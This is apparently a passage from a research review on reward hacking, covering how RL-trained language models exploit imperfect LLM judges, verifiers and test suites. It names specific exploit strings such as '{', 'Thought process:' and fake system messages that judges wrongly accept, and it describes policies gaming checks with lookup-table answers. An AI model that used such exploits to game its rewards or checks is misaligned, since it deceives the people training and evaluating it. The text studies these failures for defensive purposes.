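The main experiment had 36 GRPO runs with seven judges. The policy had planted exploits in 33 runs and none in the other three, which were controls. Each run lasted 300 steps, with 256 answers per step (eight for each of 32 prompts). The judge was the only source of reward, and a rule-based checker hidden from the policy provided the ground truth. Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 separate problems twice each. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once the share of answers that were wrong, showed the pattern and passed the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

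The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure (false positive rate times propensity) of the 14 patterns. That pattern had the highest false positive rate in only 6 of those runs and the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 runs, it had neither.

Exposure has a smaller lead in predicting whether the policy exploits a pattern at all, which is an easier question. Given one exploited and one unexploited pattern from the 24 runs with the four main judges, exposure ranks the exploited one higher 97% of the time, compared with 94% for FPR alone and 85% for propensity alone. So testing the judge is enough to find most of the dangerous patterns, and propensity helps mainly in predicting which weakness the policy will use first when a judge has several.

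Planting 14 patterns at once replaced a large share of the fine-tuning examples, about a quarter. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained six more policies with only two planted patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure disagreed with FPR or with propensity. Each pair had two runs, and the table shows the first.

| Pair | Pattern | Propensity | FPR | Expected rewards per step | First exploited |
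|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim of authority ("my advanced algorithms") | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes, at step 60 |
| A | Claim of a proof, without the proof | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| B | "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes, at step 40 |
| B | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | No |
| C | Claim of a proof, without the proof | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes, at step 60 |
| C | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

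The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. Predicting from the false positive rate alone would have given the wrong pattern in pairs A and B, and predicting from propensity alone would have given the wrong one in pair C.

Exposure also roughly predicts when exploitation starts. In the 12 main runs, the starting step was close to 280 divided by the number of expected rewards per step. For the date parser, this means exploitation would start at about step 90 for the unfinished function and about step 400 for the today's-date trick, after a 300-step run would have ended. In the main runs, exploitation never started for a pattern with fewer than 1.92 expected rewards per step. The forecasts for later runs covered wide ranges, such as steps 44 to 153, and in the six two-pattern runs exploitation began about a third earlier than predicted.

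### Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide

One comparison used two related judges, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and a verifier that other researchers had fine-tuned from it. On 1,000 of the policy's own answers, half right and half wrong, the fine-tuned verifier scored 97.9% and the base model 93.3%. Yet on hard problems the policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the base model in only one.

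Both judges evaluated the same starting policies, so the difference came from the judges. The fine-tuned verifier accepted "{" on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, while the base model accepted them on 13% and 37%. An accuracy test built from ordinary answers contains hardly any strings like these, so a judge can become better at spotting ordinary mistakes while accepting more nonsense.

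Accurate judges aren't necessarily easier to exploit. xVerify-0.5B-I had the highest accuracy of the four main judges, 98.5%, but no policy exploited it, and it accepted no exploit string on more than 0.4% of problems.

### Why only hard prompts?

Lyu and colleagues ran the four main judges on hard problems, which the base policy had solved once or twice in eight tries, and on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 7 of the 12 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy problems. Some patterns did not become more common on easy problems even with 9.4 expected rewards per step, three times as many as the unfinished function receives.

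The judges accepted about 15% of exploit answers on both easy and hard problems. But at the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and only 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones.

The judge's rejections widen this gap. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, and we ignore the constant 7/8, an accepted answer receives √((1 − q)/q) and a rejected one −√(q/(1 − q)). A pattern that the judge accepts with probability f then has an average advantage of

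$$f\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}} - (1-f)\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}} = \frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

An exploit's average advantage is positive only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the rest of the group. An exploit with an FPR of 60% has an average advantage of +1.0 when the judge accepts 20% of answers, but about −0.1 when it accepts 65%. Training would therefore reinforce the exploit on hard prompts, where the judge accepts few answers, and slowly remove it on easy ones. Adding this correction to exposure raised the ranking test result above from 97% to 99%.

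Some GRPO variants skip the division by the standard deviation. Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted exploit would still be worth about twice as much on hard problems as on easy ones, so this change alone wouldn't remove the effect. The hard and easy sets drew on different mixes of two problem collections, which complicates the comparison. The gap in acceptance also appears within one collection, but Lyu and colleagues did not train on hard and easy problems from a single source.

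In an earlier experiment, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic with a correct verifier, modified to also accept any answer containing a chosen word. According to Gupta and Joshi, the loss in accuracy followed a similar product, the word's initial frequency multiplied by the average advantage of answers that contained it. A word that triggered acceptance only half the time did not become common in the models' answers.

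Egashira and colleagues also found that the policy learned a style of answer along with the trigger word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy mostly put it in front of correct reasoning. When it was "python", the policy wrote Python-like code followed by an invented output, and its arithmetic got much worse. The verifier's overall false positive rate can be very low at the start of such a run, because few answers contain the trigger yet.

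### After the first exploit

A generator sometimes replaces its first exploit with another. In pair B, the use of "{" rose sharply at step 40, followed by "Thought process:" at step 50, and by step 300 "Thought process:" had replaced "{". Similar replacements happened in three of the four runs with pairs A and B.

The average-advantage formula explains why. Once most answers in a group consist of "{", the share that the judge accepts approaches its FPR on "{", which is 69%. Another "{" then gains nothing on average, while "Thought process:", with an FPR of 86%, still does better than its group. An exploit with high exposure therefore comes first, but one with a higher FPR can replace it if the policy still produces it. In one run with pair A, the policy had stopped producing the pattern with the higher FPR, and the first exploit remained.

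Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected a single exploit. In the two runs where they blocked the original winner, a different exploit took off only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had. Ranking patterns by exposure predicted the new winner in three of the four runs, while ranking by FPR alone predicted none. In the remaining run, the pattern ranked first by exposure had an FPR of 30%. The judge already accepted 26% of the policy's answers, so this pattern had little advantage and its use stayed flat.

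### How much depends on the planting?

No exploit took off in the three control runs, which used a policy with no planted exploits. Even if the judge had accepted every exploit, that policy would have earned fewer than 0.03 rewards per step, about 1/70 of the lowest rate at which a pattern took off. The experiment therefore shows which planted exploit becomes dominant, but not that a small policy would find these exploits unaided within 300 steps. The 12 exploited runs also came from only three fine-tuned starting points.

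Larger policies may behave differently. They may also find patterns outside the 14 that Lyu and colleagues looked for, which this kind of audit would miss because it can score only patterns that someone has thought of.

Planting exploits isn't entirely artificial, however, because fine-tuning data can contain them by accident. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers fine-tuned six models on another model's worked solutions, of which 1.2% contained reward hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

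Policies have also found exploits that nobody planted. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), a policy with only half a billion parameters, trained with GRPO against an LLM judge, collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on a set of competition mathematics problems. Gupta and Joshi add that most of these runs ended in empty answers. An agent trained in *Gaia2* (2026) learned to overwhelm its judge with increasingly complex strings of code. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a weak judge's scores climbed well ahead of a stronger panel's.

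### Collapse into empty openers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), reports the best-known case of a loophole that nobody planted. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received each question, the policy's answer and a reference answer, and output yes or no. The researchers used REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO, with four answers per question.

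During training, the answers shrank sharply to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. For 94% of them, its whole answer was "Thought Process:", and for another 3% it was "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these empty answers.

A likely reason this policy found the exploit without any planting is that such openers are the normal first words of a real answer, so the policy only had to stop early. Zhao and colleagues did not measure its propensity to do this. This is a single collapsed run, so it doesn't show how often such collapses happen.

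They then tested ten of these "master keys", including a single space, punctuation marks and the word for "solution" in several languages, on a range of judges and five sets of questions. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 81% of the empty answers, Qwen2.5-72B 67%, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and OpenAI's o1 6%. Individual rates varied widely. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a single space on 58% of one set of mathematics problems but never on a set of general questions.

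Newer judges have weak spots too. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted "Thought process:" on 3% of problems but "{" on 85%. Qwen3.8-27B, also from 2026, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and "True" on 0.4%, and never accepted the other strings.

Within the Qwen2.5 family, the judges with 7 and 14 billion parameters had low FPRs and judged well, while the larger ones, with 32 and 72 billion, accepted more empty answers. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of the policy's answer. Consistent with this, hiding the question from the 72-billion-parameter judge cut its average FPR from 79% to 3% on one mathematics set, but only from 62% to 50% on one set of general reasoning questions. Hiding the question isn't a complete fix for mathematics either,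 because Qwen3.6-35B-A3B often accepted "{" without seeing the question.

Asking the judge to reason step by step and taking a majority vote over five verdicts lowered the average false positive rate from 67% to 51% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge but raised it from 13% to 40% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

### The retrained judge

Zhao and colleagues' main remedy was to train the judge on examples of empty answers. They started from an existing collection of 160,000 graded answers. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a worked solution, kept only its first sentence and labelled that sentence a wrong answer. A typical example is "we need to find the mode, median, and average". None of the ten master keys appeared in the training data. They then fine-tuned two judges, called Master-RMs, on all 180,000 examples.

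The 7-billion-parameter version accepted 0.1% of the master keys on average and 2.9% in the worst case. It also agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did, so it hadn't just become stricter overall. Most of the improvement came from the original 160,000 examples. A judge trained on those alone had an average FPR of 1.1%, compared with 13% for the model it started from. The truncated answers mattered more for the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%.

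All of these figures come from fixed lists of exploits, not from a policy in training. The recipe did less well in a later test, where *AdvJudge-Zero* retrained another judge with truncated answers and lowered its FPR only to 15% on exploit strings it had not seen. Retraining the same judge on exploits found by an automated search lowered the rate to 10%. None of the GRPO runs collapsed with a judge retrained on searched exploits, but that result doesn't cover Zhao and colleagues' recipe. Gupta and Joshi, whose review covers work up to September 2026, still list the recipe as tested only offline.

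### Passing the check without learning the rule

A policy can also exploit a verifier that works exactly as programmed. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains and whether each train goes east or west. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car".

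The verifier applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and checks whether it labels each one correctly. It can't just compare the rule with an answer key, because equivalent rules can be written in many ways. But a model can also pass this check by listing the answers ("train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west") instead of finding a rule, as the lookup table does for `parse_date`.

To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues recheck each answer on a copy of the puzzle with the objects renamed. Train 0 might become t1, while its car stays red. A rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions train 0 fails. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the original check and fails the second.

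Sixteen model configurations, each tested on 1,000 puzzles, produced about 500 shortcuts in total. Some were plain lists, while others looked like rules but named individual cars, for example "a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or car 10_1". More than 90% of the shortcuts occurred in the harder half of the puzzles. GPT-5 mini produced none at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high.

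All the shortcuts came from models trained, or presumably trained, with reinforcement learning and automatic verifiers. Helff and colleagues take this as a sign that such training causes the behaviour, but the comparison between models is weak evidence. They had to guess how OpenAI trained its models. GPT-5 nano produced nearly three quarters of the shortcuts, while the full GPT-5 produced only four. Two open models with this kind of training, Olmo 3 7B and 32B, produced none, though Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, produced 13.

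The training experiment is more convincing. It compared two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, trained identically for about 500 steps except that one was rewarded by the original check and the other by the renamed one. When the original check supplied the reward, scores under both checks rose together until about step 250. The score under the original check then kept climbing while the other levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. When the renamed check supplied the reward, the gap stayed close to zero.

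The experiment covers one kind of puzzle, one model size and one run per verifier, but it shows that a policy can find an exploit nobody planted, even against a verifier with no random errors. It also suggests that an exploit can be very rare at the start of training. The finished Olmo 3 7B, which belongs to the same family as the trained copies, wrote no shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles. If the copies were similar before training, an audit of 1,000 answers could easily have missed the exploit that one of them was using by about step 250.

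## Does every imperfect discriminator lead to reward hacking?

An imperfect discriminator does not always lead to reward hacking. Several teams have trained policies against verifiers that gave many wrong verdicts, and some of these policies learned the task almost as well as policies trained with correct rewards. The damage depends less on the number of errors than on whether the policy can learn to trigger them.

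### Random errors

Suppose a verifier's errors are random, so its chance of accepting an answer depends only on whether the answer is correct. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward r is then

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})\cdot c$$

On average, a wrong answer gets a reward equal to the discriminator's false positive rate, and a correct one gets a reward equal to its true positive rate. As long as the true positive rate is higher, a policy can raise its average reward only by being correct more often. If a reviewing agent randomly accepts 80% of correct versions of `parse_date` and 30% of wrong ones, a policy that is right 10% of the time averages a reward of 0.35 per attempt, and one that is right 60% of the time averages 0.60.

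*Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses Youden's J, defined as TPR − FPR, to measure how far a verifier's decisions are from random guessing. J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose decisions are unrelated to correctness. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant FPR, so random errors weaken the learning signal without reversing it. In the average-advantage formula, an answer gains if its acceptance rate f exceeds the group's rate q. For a policy that is right with probability p, f − q is (1 − p)J for a correct answer and −pJ for a wrong one. Correct answers therefore gain at every success rate below 1 if J is positive.

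This remains true even if most of the accepted answers are wrong. The verifier in the earlier example left only 16% of accepted functions correct on a hard task, so it is useless for deciding which of them to merge. But in training, the undeserved rewards are spread over many mistakes, each of which the verifier rejects 95% of the time. Only correct answers earn reward consistently, so such a verifier can still be good enough to train on.

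### Training with deliberately wrong rewards

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 short Python tasks from MBPP, each with three unit tests. The reward was the share of tests an answer passed, but they deliberately corrupted it. In the main experiment, with probability p, they inverted every test result for a whole group of answers, making a new random draw each time a task came up. They then scored the policy on 90 other tasks using uncorrupted tests.

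The model scored 0.487 before training and 0.890 after training with correct rewards. Compared with correct rewards, noisy rewards lowered the final score by less than one percentage point at the tested noise levels up to 20%, by 1.4 points at 25%, and by 2.0 points at 30%. The score dropped substantially from 40% upwards. These figures are averages over three to six runs per setting, and the uncertainty is larger than the losses. At 20% noise, for example, the data are compatible with a loss of 2.9 points. Part of the improvement came from learning to produce a proper code block, because the penalty for leaving it out was never corrupted.

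Inverting whole groups is a mild form of noise. It flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so at noise rate p the average update is 1 − 2p times the correct one, or 80% of it at 10% noise. Noise on individual answers can also change the ranking within a group. Plesner and colleagues got a best score of 0.900 without noise. At 10% noise, the best score was 0.891 when they inverted whole groups, 0.864 when they inverted individual answers, and 0.854 when they inverted individual test results. The last two figures are each based on only two runs. No real verifier judges every answer to a task wrongly the first time it sees the task and correctly the next, and Plesner and colleagues say that their noise doesn't model persistent blind spots.

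Other experiments show how much the tolerance varies. Gupta and Joshi describe one by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72% on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 76% without noise. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where J is still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, with a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. Random flips lowered their models' scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, although part of this loss may have occurred because they left out a standard limit on the size of updates.

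The choice of model also matters because a model can improve even when its rewards are random. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones, while Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 55% of them, while a Llama model could do so for only 4%. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Some of the apparent tolerance of noise may therefore be specific to those models and the older benchmarks.

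### When one mistake pays better than a correct answer

The formula for random errors doesn't hold when the verifier accepts some kinds of wrong answers more often than others. Suppose the reviewing agent accepts 80% of correct versions of `parse_date` and 5% of most wrong ones, but 90% of the wrong versions that use the today's-date trick, perhaps because the trick looks like careful error handling. If 2% of the wrong versions use it, the overall FPR is only 6.7% and J is 0.73, so the verifier looks good.

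A policy that always writes a correct function earns 0.80 per attempt, while one that always uses the today's-date trick earns 0.90. A policy's average reward is the average of the verifier's acceptance rates for each kind of answer, weighted by how often the policy produces that kind. It is highest when the policy produces only the kind accepted most often. A reward is therefore safe under unlimited optimisation only if the verifier accepts correct answers more often than every kind of wrong answer the policy can reach. Comparing the TPR with the average FPR doesn't show whether this condition holds.

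A policy that learns the task first can still learn to hack the reward. Once nearly all its functions are correct, the reviewer accepts about 80% of each group, but an occasional today's-date function still has a positive average advantage because the reviewer accepts it more often. Correct answers would eventually replace a trick with a 60% acceptance rate, but the trick can spread early in training, while the reviewer accepts few answers overall. If correct answers are rare at that stage, the policy may stop producing them before they can replace the trick.

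Egashira and colleagues found that removing some of a verifier's errors can make training worse. In one of their arithmetic experiments, the verifier accepted wrong results within a certain relative distance of the correct one. The false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, after which almost every answer earned the same reward and true accuracy levelled off. They then halved the accepted range, so that the verifier accepted wrong results only above the correct one, or only below it. The trained policies did worse, although this verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers. A one-sided tolerance seems to push the policy towards consistently over- or underestimating, whereas errors on both sides leave it near the right answer.

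### A test suite with real holes

A test suite's errors are systematic rather than random. If a wrong program passes once, it passes every time the policy writes it. By the argument above, this could lead to hacking, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether it does. Zhang preregistered the main hypotheses and the criterion for harm before collecting the results.

The experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps. Five runs used MBPP's original tests as the reward, about three per task, and five used roughly 105 automatically generated tests per task from an extension called MBPP+. Everything else was the same. The MBPP+ tests also provided the ground truth on 292 tasks that the policies had not trained on.

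The original tests gave 8.4 points more reward during training than the larger suites, but policies trained on the larger suites did only 0.2 points better on the new tasks. The upper bound on this difference was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin that Zhang had set in advance. About 15% of the rewarded programs failed the larger suite. This share hardly changed between the first and last quarters of training, so the policy didn't learn to collect more undeserved reward.

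Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger suite and found that about 48% were wrong (uncertainty range 36% to 61%). Most of the others failed because of time limits, differences in convention, defects in the larger suite, or inputs that violated the task description. The wrong programs looked like genuine attempts to solve the task. In the most persistent case, all 55 wrong programs were different.

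The leaks also existed before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and measured how often a program that passed the original tests failed the larger suite. This audit predicted which tasks would give undeserved reward, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On tasks where the audit found a leak, 46% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2% on the rest.

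The false positives didn't spread partly because, as Zhang points out, the suite gives a correct program and an undetected wrong one the same reward. Both have an acceptance rate of 100% in the average-advantage formula, so neither is reinforced over the other when they appear in the same group. Only wrong code is reinforced when every accepted program in a group is wrong, which happened in about 12% of groups with at least one accepted program. But each hole in the tests is specific to one task, so a wrong program that passes the tests for sorting a list gets no reward on a task about prime numbers. By contrast, "Thought process:" worked on almost every question and took no effort to write.

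Two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, similarly showed no growth during fresh 800-step training runs in groups that rewarded only false positives, although there were too few Llama runs to rule out a moderate increase. The effect on new tasks is less clear, because policies trained on the original tests did 1.6 points worse on leaky tasks in the first model family but 1.4 points better in the DeepSeek family.

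The finding of little harm also has limits. Training improved the first model by only about 2 points on the new tasks, so a loss of 0.75 points, which is consistent with the data, would be more than a third of the gain. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the programs were short. A coding agent in a large repository can do things that no MBPP solution can, such as changing the tests.

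### A weak and a strong judge

Judges of open-ended answers make the same errors on far more prompts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as a fact the answer should mention. An LLM judge decided which criteria the answer met, and the reward was their share of the total weight.

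The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of a reference panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the scientific ones. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of each. The weak judge's mistakes tended to be lenient, especially in science, where it wrongly credited 20% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 4%.

During training with the weak judge, the judge's scores rose sharply, while the panel's scores rose much less and then levelled off. To see what the policy was learning, the researchers checked the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit every 25 steps and counted those that all three panel members rejected.

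| Training judge | Field | Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, nearly two thirds of the policy's apparent progress was false. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, this policy peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain. The policy trained with the strong judge ended at 0.316. The weak judge's errors therefore wasted much of the training and later reversed some of the gain, but the policy still ended above its starting score on this test.

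The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied the required statement without making it, or touched on the right topic without making the right claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but the mix was almost identical for both judges and stayed stable during training. Unlike a flaw in a single test suite, this leniency lets a policy use the same strategy on every question, covering many topics loosely and collecting credit for each.

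Larger policies exploited the weak medical judge about as much as the 7-billion-parameter policy did. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters also started at about 39% false new credit and climbed by about 25 points. They earned higher scores from the panel than the 7-billion-parameter policy, so they were better at the task. Hacking a weak judge is therefore not limited to small models. If every fixed verifier failed against a stronger generator, we would expect exploitation to get worse with size, but there was no sign of that over this limited range.

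A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. When the panel members compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model to the policy trained with the strong medical judge on 78% of questions. The trained policy's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, which left little to discourage padding or false claims. In this case the judge applied the rubric fairly well, and the policy exploited what the rubric left out. (All of these results come from a single training run per setting, and the reference panel consists of language models. The panel's members matched human experts' verdicts about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did, so its advantage over the strong judge is uncertain.)

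Plesner and colleagues made a similar comparison for code. They replaced the real tests with a judge that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a judge of 30 billion parameters, the policy reached 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with correct rewards. With a judge of 4 billion, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined to 0.652, while the judge's scores kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct results. There was only one run per judge, but the smaller judge led to a much larger loss than random noise did.

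### What do false negatives cost?

A false negative usually just slows learning, because it doesn't teach the policy anything false about the task. The effect can still be considerable, because false negatives are common in rule-based checkers. Xu and colleagues audited 226,000 rejected mathematics answers and found that 38.5% were correct, mostly rejected because of their language, formatting or notation. According to Gupta and Joshi, correcting these verdicts raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

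A policy can often learn to work around such errors. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer written in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual. The OLMo model learned to confuse the language detector by repeating certain English words. But a policy can't work around a verifier that rejects every answer in a subject, so it learns nothing in that subject.

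At the same J, false positives do somewhat more harm than false negatives. Gupta and Joshi report that in the experiments of *Rate or Fate?*, a policy trained with a J of 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. The two kinds of error also interact. In the today's-date example, the trick wins only because the reviewer rejects a fifth of the correct functions. If the reviewer accepted them all, correct functions would earn 1.0 against the trick's 0.9, and training would favour correct code even with the false positive still in place. This interaction matters most on hard problems. One verifier in Gupta and Joshi's review rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. Correct answers to the hard problems therefore earned 0.51, and a trick would beat them if the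 verifier accepted it more than 51% of the time.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, try to correct for verifier errors within the training update. If a team knows both error rates, it can reverse the formula for random errors by subtracting the FPR from each reward and dividing by J. The division also magnifies chance variation, tenfold if J is 0.1. A second version needs only the false negative rate, which Cai and colleagues estimate during training by having a small model recheck some rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points from these corrections with real verifiers. Nobody has tested them against an error that the policy can exploit, and a correction based on averages would do nothing about the gap between 0.80 and 0.90 in the date-parser example.

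### Repetition, reach and training pressure

A policy can learn to exploit a discriminator's errors only if they repeat, and it matters whether they repeat within one task or across many. Plesner and colleagues' noise changed each time a task came up, so no answer could rely on it. The gaps in MBPP's tests were permanent, but each let a different incorrect program pass on a different task. The weak rubric judge gave undeserved credit for the same habit across thousands of questions, and the share of new credit that was undeserved rose steadily only in that case.

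Even a repeatable error does no harm if the policy never produces the answer that triggers it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which eight models could overwrite the program that tested their answers. Only two learned to do it without earlier examples of hacking. In another experiment, researchers built eight biases into a judge. Policies discovered six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. Biases less closely tied to the task took longer to find, so a short test run can easily miss them.

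How hard to train depends on the kind of error. More steps can make up for random errors, unless a penalty holds the policy near its starting point, in which case training can settle permanently below the score it would reach with correct rewards. When errors are repeatable, the same penalty can help by limiting how far the policy moves towards an exploit, and extra steps can do harm, as they did after step 200 on HealthBench. A team can't tell from the training reward which kind of error it is dealing with. In all four main rubric runs, the training judge's scores were at or near their highest at the final checkpoint, even in the two where the panel's scores had peaked long before.

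## How reliable are tests and reviewing agents as judges of code?

Most code pipelines rely on tests, reviewing agents or both. Tests run the program, but only on a few of its possible inputs. A reviewing agent can consider the program as a whole, but it can misread the code, or find a fault and approve the change anyway.

### Why does a finite test suite accept wrong programs?

`parse_date` accepts an unlimited number of strings, so a suite of 40 tests leaves nearly all of its behaviour unchecked. The suite can still be useful, because many mistakes, such as swapping the day and the month, affect a large share of inputs. The leap-year mistake described earlier affects very few, so the suite catches it only if somebody thought to test century years.

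*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes two weaknesses in the tests of SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported issues in real open-source projects. Some tests never run the code a fix changed, while others run it without checking the behaviour that matters. For example, a test that calls `parse_date("31/02/2026")` and checks only that the program doesn't crash will pass even if the function wrongly returns 3 March.

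A fix can also pass all the developers' tests and still break something else. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that 36.4% of the fixes that passed these tests but were certainly wrong made faulty extra changes to the program's behaviour. It also found that agents' scores are notably higher when the benchmark runs only the test files that the original human fix modified.

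Other programs give the right answer too slowly. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks each path edge by edge. In a random tree with 100,000 nodes, the paths are short and this takes around a million steps, but if the nodes form a single chain, it takes about 5 billion. The program would therefore pass random tests, and a test would need a tree deliberately built with long paths to expose it.

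Each new test also needs a correct expected answer. He and colleagues take these answers from human-written solutions to the same problem, and keep only those on which the solutions agree. A team building a new feature has no such solutions, so the coding agent often writes the tests as well. If the agent wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, its test will expect 29 February 1900 to be valid, and its faulty function will pass. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) summarises research in which the errors of model-written verifiers were tightly clustered, a sign of shared biases, while human errors varied widely.

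### What do the 60% and 46% figures measure?

To motivate their work, He et al. write that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a collection of programming problems, are wrong. They add that 46% of the programs that pass the tests in CodeContests, a similar collection, are correct but too slow.

They took both figures from another source, apparently *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced CodeContests. From each collection, the AlphaCode researchers took 50 problems that a 1-billion-parameter model had solved, and checked one passing program per problem by hand.

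| Collection | Tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% | not applicable |
| CodeContests, before extra tests and filtering | 12 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 204 | 4% | 46% |

The 46% therefore includes the 4% that were wrong, and only about 42% were correct but too slow. The uncertainty is also large because each collection had only 50 programs. The 60% for APPS represents 30 programs, with a range of roughly 46% to 74%.

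The AlphaCode researchers call the third column a false positive rate, but it is the share of accepted programs that are wrong, or one minus the precision. The APPS figure therefore means that 60% of accepted programs were wrong, not that the tests accept 60% of wrong programs. The model had 10,000 attempts at each APPS problem and a million at each CodeContests problem. As the retry arithmetic showed, a weak generator with that many attempts will get some wrong programs past a suite that rejects nearly all of them. A current coding agent would probably do much better on the same tests.

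Most of the extra CodeContests tests are existing inputs with a small change, such as two characters swapped or a number altered. These caught nearly all the wrong answers but not the slow programs, probably because the contest site Codeforces doesn't display test cases longer than about 400 characters in full, so the collection lacked the very large inputs that slow programs fail on.

### The same tests with different generators

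He and colleagues measured the precision of several test suites. Three models each wrote ten programs for each of 1,253 contest problems, and the contests' official tests or verdicts served as the ground truth. The table compares the tests of TACO, an existing collection, with HardTests, the suite they built.

| Generator | Tests | Precision on the easiest problems | Precision on the hardest problems | Average over four levels |
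|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | TACO | 96% | 18% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | HardTests | 95% | 56% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | TACO | 99.8% | 63% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | HardTests | 99% | 82% | 93% |

The TACO tests appear to be excellent judges of code on easy problems and poor ones on hard problems. On the hardest problems, passing the tests is much stronger evidence that a program is correct if GPT-4o wrote it.

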